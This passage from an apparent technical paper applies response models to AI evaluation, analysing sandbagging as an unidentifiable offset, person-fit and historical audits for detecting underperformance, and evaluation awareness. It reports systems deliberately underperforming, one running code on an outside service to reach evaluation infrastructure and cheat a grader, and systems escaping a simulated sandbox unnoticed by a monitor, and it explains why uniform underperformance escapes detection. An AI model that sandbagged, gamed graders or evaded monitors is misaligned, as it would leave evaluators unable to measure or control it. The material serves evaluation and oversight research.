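where $Z$ is the task's unobserved difficulty and $s$ sets the time scale. The hazard rises within a task if $\kappa$ is above 1, stays constant at 1 and falls below 1. METR's curve with slope $\beta$ is compatible with every $\kappa\ge\beta$, given a suitable distribution of $Z$. Claude Opus 4.6 had a slope of about 0.6, so its curve allows a falling, constant or rising hazard.

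Repeated runs of the same task can narrow down $\kappa$. If runs are independent given the task, two runs both succeed with probability $e^{-2Z(t/s)^\kappa}$. This is also the chance that one run succeeds on an equally difficult task $2^{1/\kappa}$ times as long. With a slope of 0.6, two runs of a task at the 50% horizon would both succeed 33% of the time if $\kappa=0.6$, 40% if $\kappa=1$ and 45% if $\kappa=2$. The method assumes that the distribution of $Z$ is the same at every task length.

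Zhao applied it to two releases of METR's data and found no evidence of a falling hazard. When Zhao compared runs from different batches, the intervals indicated a rising hazard for all five frontier systems in the older release and for three of five in the newer one. But when Zhao used only the newer tasks that METR had timed with people, none of the ten frontier systems had an interval that excluded a constant hazard.

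Interpreting $\kappa$ as a change within a task also requires assuming that the first steps of a long task are as easy as they would be if the task ended there. METR observes each task at only one length and records only the end result. If longer tasks also have harder beginnings, success falls faster with length, as it would with a rising hazard. Zhao proves that no analysis of end results can distinguish these explanations when the data are compatible with both.

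The assumption failed in Zhao's own experiments. The language model Qwen3-8B worked through chains of simple arithmetic steps, attempting 100 problems eight times each at two lengths. In the first experiment, it got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when the task had 48. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop at lengths of 48 and 96. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the drop in Qwen3-8B and about half in gpt-oss-20b.

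These artificial tasks show that the assumption needs testing, though not that METR's longer tasks have harder beginnings. Zhao suggests writing tasks of different lengths that share their opening steps, and recording whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint. Running the same problem at both lengths then gives an exact test of whether the extra length makes the shared steps harder.

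## When the system can choose how well to perform

Response models assume that a system tries to pass every task. A system that passes 50 of the 100 example tasks may be doing its best, or it may have deliberately failed some tasks it could have passed, which AI researchers call sandbagging. Sandbagging matters most in tests for dangerous capabilities, where a weak result can lead to an earlier release or lighter safeguards.

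### The offset model

Let $\lambda$ be the system's capability, on the same scale as ability, and let $\delta$ be an unknown offset. The ability that the system displays in its results is

$$\theta=\lambda-\delta.$$

In the simplest case, the offset is the same on every task. The chance of passing task $j$ is then $1/(1+e^{-a_j(\lambda-\delta-b_j)})$, which depends on capability and offset only through their difference. A system of capability 2 with an offset of 2 is as likely to produce any row of results as a system of capability 0 that performs as well as it can.

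The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to capability is the ordinary score $S(\theta)$, and the derivative with respect to the offset is $-S(\theta)$. The information matrix for the pair is therefore

$$I(\theta)\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The Fisher information matrix has determinant zero, so it has no inverse and gives no finite bound for capability. We can also show directly that no unbiased estimator of capability exists. If capability and offset both rise by one unit, the probabilities of all the results stay the same, so the average of any estimator stays the same too. But the average of an unbiased estimator would have to rise by one unit.

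Adding tasks doesn't help, because 50 times as many tasks multiply every entry of the matrix by 50 and the determinant is still zero. The ordinary Cramér–Rao bound still holds, but it applies to displayed ability, the value that maximum likelihood approaches when the response model leaves out the offset. On the 100-task test, the standard error of 0.24 at ability 0 correctly describes how much the estimate would vary if the system took the test again and held back by the same amount, but it doesn't measure how far capability lies above the estimate.

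### Tasks with no offset

A finite bound returns if the evaluator knows that the system doesn't hold back on some of the tasks. Let $I_U$ be the information from these unaffected tasks and $I_A$ the information from the others. The matrix becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}I_U+I_A&-I_A\\-I_A&I_A\end{pmatrix},$$

and the entry of its inverse that bounds the variance for capability is $1/I_U$. The affected tasks cancel out. They help to estimate the offset but add nothing about capability.

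Suppose a system of capability 0 can't hold back on 20 of the 100 tasks, four at each difficulty. Those 20 supply 3.41 units of information, so the standard error for capability is at least 0.54, the same bound as without the other 80 tasks. If the true offset is small, the standard error of the estimated offset is about 0.61. The evaluator could distinguish an estimated offset from zero with 95% confidence only if it reached about 1.2.

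The capability estimate depends on the assumption that the system does not hold back on the 20 tasks. If it holds back by 0.3 on them and by more on the rest, the estimate is 0.3 too low, and the error can't be detected from the results. Graded samples of ordinary work for users might serve as unaffected tasks, if the system has no reason to suspect a test.

Knowing that the offset affects some tasks more than others also helps. Suppose the full offset applies to half the tasks and a half-size offset applies to the rest, with the same mix of difficulties in each group. Estimating the offset then removes 90% of the information, by the formula for estimating a carry-over term. This leaves the 100-task test with 1.7 units, for a standard error of 0.77.

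### A prior for the offset

An evaluator can instead treat the offset as a random draw from a distribution with a known mean and a standard deviation $s$. The error in the capability estimate then has two independent parts, one from chance in the results and one from the offset, and its variance is about

$$\frac{1}{I(\theta)}+s^2.$$

With $s=0.5$, the 100-task test gives $1/17.06+0.25=0.309$, which is equivalent to 3.24 units of information instead of 17.06. Under the missing-information principle, the offset is missing data, and 81% of the information is missing. The offset acts like a family effect in a test whose tasks all belong to one family.

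| Tasks | Standard error with no offset | Information with the offset | Standard error with the offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.24 | 3.24 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 3.91 | 0.51 |
| 5,000 | 0.03 | 3.98 | 0.50 |

The standard error can't fall below 0.5, or about 87 points on CAISI's scale, however many tasks the evaluator adds. If two systems have independent offsets, the standard error of the difference in their capabilities also rises, from 0.34 to 0.79 on the 100-task test. Equal offsets cancel out in the comparison.

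For sandbagging, the mean of the distribution should be above zero, since a system can perform below its ability but not above it. If systems hold back by 0.5 on average, the evaluator should add 0.5 to every estimate. Both the mean and the standard deviation are the evaluator's assumptions, and the test results can't correct either.

### One-sided limits on capability

If the offset can't be negative, a lower limit on capability needs no prior. Capability is then at least as high as displayed ability, so a lower confidence limit for displayed ability is also a lower limit for capability. For a system that passes 50 tasks on the 100-task test, the 95% lower limit is −0.40, but the results give no upper limit on capability.

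Econometricians call this partial identification, meaning that even unlimited data would narrow the unknown quantity only to a range. An evaluator who can argue that the offset is at most 1 gets a range bounded on both sides, from −0.40 to 1.40. With 5,000 tasks, the range would be −0.06 to 1.06. More tasks narrow the range, but its width never falls below 1.

One can also work backward from a capability threshold to find how much the system would have to hold back to be above it. Suppose a developer must add safeguards if capability exceeds 1.5. The upper limit for displayed ability is 0.40, so the system is below the threshold unless it held back by more than 1.1. Publishing that figure lets readers decide whether holding back that much is plausible.

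Testing under several conditions can raise the lower limit. Changing the prompt, the tools or adding some training may change the offset while capability stays the same, as long as the training doesn't teach new skills. The condition with the highest displayed ability gives the best lower limit. But the evaluator has to allow for the bias from picking the highest estimate. If five conditions all have the same displayed ability, the largest estimate is about 0.28 too high on average. Using a 99% limit for each condition keeps the overall chance of error to 5%, and puts the lower limit 0.56 below the largest estimate instead of 0.40.

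A shortage of hard tasks also leaves an evaluator with only a lower bound on capability. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested the system on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on its capabilities. METR still judged that the system probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based that judgment on the tests, trends in earlier systems and information from Anthropic. Harder tasks would have helped METR, but they wouldn't reveal a uniform offset.

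### Results above capability

Contamination, the presence of test answers in the training data, reverses the sign of the offset. Suppose a system of capability 0 has memorised the answers to 20 of the 100 tasks, four at each difficulty. It passes about 60 tasks, which gives an estimate of 0.59, so the offset is −0.59. If this inflation is the only possible distortion, the results set an upper limit on capability but no lower limit. If the system may also have held back, the results set neither limit.

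Exploiting the grader has the same effect. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, once gave a system a cybersecurity task that a setup error had made impossible. According to the institute, the system tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation infrastructure. If it had succeeded, it would have received a pass that it could not have earned honestly. The institute uses an automated monitor to find cheating, and treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds because it may miss some cases.

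### Hidden test sets

Evaluators often keep tasks secret to prevent inflated results. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design* analyzes this as a game in which the evaluator commits to a testing procedure and the developer then trains a system to do well on it. A developer that knows the exact tasks gains only by improving performance on them, but if the tasks are secret, its best strategy is to do well on whatever it thinks might appear.

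A secret test set still leaks through the published results, because a developer that submits many versions learns which changes help. The Ladder algorithm, which Blum and Hardt proposed in 2015, limits the leak by publishing a new result only when it beats the previous best by a fixed margin plus random noise. With a margin of one percentage point and no noise, a system that scored 80.6% after a previous best of 80% would still appear as 80%. In a related method, the evaluator compares results on secret tasks with results on a public set, and releases the secret result only when the two differ noticeably. With typical settings, a developer that isn't gaming the test sees the secret result in about 5% of rounds.

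Neither method stops a developer from training for the kind of task the benchmark contains. Stanford AIMS Lab argues that to prevent this, evaluators must hide both the tasks and the process that generates them.

These incentives work only when the developer wants a high result. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the developer or the system may prefer a low result. Keeping the tasks secret then helps much less, because a system that recognizes the kind of test can hold back even on tasks it has never seen. To discourage that, the evaluator would have to make the test hard to distinguish from ordinary work.

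### Person-fit statistics

An offset that differs between tasks can leave traces in the pattern of results. Person-fit statistics compare a system's row with the pattern that the response model predicts at its estimated ability. A common one, $l_z$, is the log-likelihood of the row minus its expected value, divided by its standard deviation. For the two-parameter response model this equals

$$l_z=\frac{\sum_j a_j(\hat\theta-b_j)\,[x_j-P_j(\hat\theta)]}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2(\hat\theta-b_j)^2P_j(\hat\theta)[1-P_j(\hat\theta)]}}.$$

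The standardized person-fit statistic falls when a system fails easy tasks or passes hard ones. For a system that fits the response model, it averages about 0, with a standard deviation near 1.

The table shows how many tasks each of three systems is expected to pass at each difficulty on the 100-task test. The third system fails every task in one category, which makes up a quarter of the tasks at each difficulty, and tries to pass the rest.

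| System | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | All | Typical $l_z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability 0, no offset | 17.6 | 14.6 | 10.0 | 5.4 | 2.4 | 50 | 0 |
| Capability 1, offset of 1 on every task | 17.6 | 14.6 | 10.0 | 5.4 | 2.4 | 50 | 0 |
| Capability 1, fails one category | 14.3 | 13.2 | 11.0 | 7.5 | 4.0 | 50 | −2.7 |

All three get an ability estimate of about 0, but only the third has an unusual pattern. No person-fit statistic can detect the second system's offset, because its results have the same distribution as the first system's. The system that memorised 20 answers would typically have an $l_z$ of about −1.3, which is only mildly unusual.

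In August 2026, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used their safety-benchmark calibration to test this statistic on 196 HarmBench questions, in runs where instructions in the prompt had changed the model's behaviour. The test used no earlier results from the model. It flagged a run if $l_z$ was −0.87 or lower. A tenth of 171 ordinary models scored in that range, which sets the false-positive rate at 10%. If $l_z$ followed a standard normal distribution, the cut-off would be −1.28, so the ordinary models varied less than the theory predicts.

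| Change in behaviour | Runs flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In one category of questions | 28 of 31 | 90% |
| Only on questions containing a trigger | 29 of 30 | 97% |
| On every question | 11 of 31 | 35% |

In two of the three groups of uniform runs, the statistic flagged 18–20% of runs, not far above the false-positive rate. In the third it flagged 70%, perhaps because the change there was not equally large on all questions. The researchers repeated one uniform group and one group with a change in a single category, using 100 questions instead of 196. The statistic flagged 1 of 11 uniform runs, compared with 2 before, and 11 of 11 single-category runs, compared with 10 before.

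With so few runs, the 90% rate has a 95% interval of about 75% to 97%. Given the false-positive rate, if 5% of systems underperformed selectively and the statistic caught 93% of them, only about a third of flagged systems would be underperforming. The cut-off comes from the same models as the calibration, so the false-positive rate could be different for a new family of models.

### Audits that need earlier results

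The second audit compares a new ability estimate, based on 40 questions, with the model's historical estimate and flags any change larger than the smallest difference that 40 questions can resolve. On these benchmarks a refusal usually counts as a pass, so the induced caution raised the estimates, as contamination would on a capability test. Uniform changes raised them by a median of 1.69 units and by as much as 3.94, while selective changes raised them by 0.24 to 0.35.

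Forty well-matched tasks of discrimination 1 would give a standard error of 0.32, which explains why the ability comparison suits uniform changes. It flagged 84% of the uniform runs, including all those that person-fit had missed in the two groups with low detection. For each kind of run, 94–97% were flagged by at least one of the two audits. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues give no false-positive rate for the ability comparison or for the combination, but the combination's rate must be at least 10%.

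The historical estimate plays the same role as the unaffected tasks in the offset model and depends on the same kind of assumption. If a system has held back by the same amount since its first test, its ability estimate never shifts. A new frontier system has no history before its release, when evaluators most need one.

The third audit, a response fingerprint, compares a system's individual answers with stored ones, mainly to check whether a provider has substituted a different model. The researchers collected new answers to 500 questions from each of 16 endpoints, the addresses through which providers serve models. The method identified 13 of 14 distinct models and correctly did not separate two catalogue entries that appeared to be the same model.

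Fingerprints can distinguish models of equal ability. A 40-question ability test failed to separate 41 of 8,911 pairs of models, but the models in those pairs had different results on a median of 1,052 questions. Repeated runs of the same endpoint also differed, on a median of 2.8% of questions on one benchmark and 25% on another, so each comparison needs its own baseline. One endpoint's results on TruthfulQA differed from those of two months earlier on 33.6% of questions, compared with 2.0% expected from repetition alone. The fingerprint shows that its behaviour changed, but not whether the cause was a new model, a new setting or a new offset. The published rates cover identification and differences between repeated runs, but don't include an overall false-positive rate for detecting a change.

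Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that models following a prompt are probably easier to catch than models trained to vary their behaviour. Their experiments also concern caution on safety benchmarks rather than skill on capability tests. On a capability test, a system that could judge how hard each task is might fail mainly the hard ones, and its results would then resemble those of a weaker system doing its best.

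### Evaluation awareness

A system has to recognize tests in order to hold back only during them. Frontier systems now often suggest on their own that they might be in a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same research, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

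*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examines both the propensity and the ability of systems to distinguish evaluation from deployment. A system that suspected a test in every conversation would score 100% on propensity but have no ability to tell the two apart.

Awareness of a test also does not establish an offset, a difference between what a system does and what it could do, because a system that notices a test may try just as hard. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in safety evaluations with similar decisions in real use at OpenAI. All six had lower success rates in the evaluations. Telling the models only that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them the correct objective or an incorrect one moved their success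 rates substantially, in opposite directions. The gaps were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong objective. Misunderstanding a test can therefore produce an offset without any intention to underperform.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can also make a capability estimate more accurate. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models a task that offered an improper shortcut. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's use of the shortcut from 34% of runs to 7%, but the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. If the shortcut always produced a pass and honest attempts passed half the time, Fable 5.2's pass rate would be 67% without the line and about 54% with it, much closer to the honest rate of 50%. Peralice calls the findings very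 tentative because the experiment covers one artificial task and took only a couple of days.

Anthropic has a measure that comes closer to capturing the effect of evaluation awareness. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviews transcripts of its behaviour, and a judge looks for cases where treating the situation as a test shaped a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 met this standard, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little about the direction or size of the changes. An evaluator needs both to correct an ability estimate. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

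An experiment could measure the effect of awareness by varying it, but this is difficult when a system already suspects a test in, say, 96% of runs. Telling it about the test would leave most runs unchanged, so the two conditions could give the same results even if suspicion had a large effect. Small effects would also be hard to detect, because the difference in measured ability between two runs of the 100-task test has a standard error of 0.34. An experiment of that size would reliably detect only effects of about one unit or more.

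Written reasoning may also become a less useful guide to awareness and effort. The same Chinese report says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous maximum of about 6 minutes. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report on the institute's tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor systems are weakening, some faster than they expected.

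### Effort in the response model

One response is to model effort as a separate variable. Psychometricians already do this for unmotivated examinees, for example by treating an answer as a guess if it came too quickly for anyone to have read the question. The approach works best when low effort leaves a visible sign.

A refusal is such a sign. In one of the institute's tests, systems tried to escape a simulated sandbox (an environment that restricts what they can reach) without alerting a monitor. 凤凰网科技 reports that the pre-release Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs. On the weakest sandbox, 45% of its actual attempts succeeded unnoticed, compared with less than 15% for earlier systems. If the refusal rate was the same on that sandbox, counting refusals as failures would lower the success rate from 45% to 16%, an offset of about 1.4 units on the logistic scale.

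The 45% is a good estimate of capability only if the refused runs would have succeeded as often as the attempted ones. The system may have refused the easier cases or the harder ones. Without assuming anything about the refused runs, we can say only that the system would have succeeded between 16% and 80% of the time if it had always tried. The lower figure assumes every refused run would have failed, and the upper assumes every one would have succeeded.

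When low effort leaves no sign, the response model needs a distribution for the offset, which can't be estimated from the results. Suppose displayed abilities across many systems follow a normal curve with standard deviation 1. Capabilities may have the same spread, with no system holding back, or they may have a standard deviation of 0.87, with independent offsets whose standard deviation is 0.5. Both explanations predict exactly the same data, however many systems and tasks there are, so the fraction of missing information for the spread of the offsets is 100%.

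This is a serious objection to reporting an estimate of effort as a finding, but a weaker one to including effort in the response model, because a model without an offset also assumes a distribution, in which every offset is zero. Making the assumption explicit lets the evaluator vary it and use evidence from outside the test.

The probability that a system held back depends heavily on what we assume about its capability. Suppose 10% of systems hold back by 2 units and the rest don't, and a system gets an ability estimate of 0 on the 100-task test. If capabilities follow a standard normal curve, the probability that this system held back is about 2%, because few systems have a capability near 2. If its size and training suggest a capability of about 2, give or take 1, the probability is 42%. With 5,000 tasks, the probabilities would change only slightly, to 1.5% and 45%.
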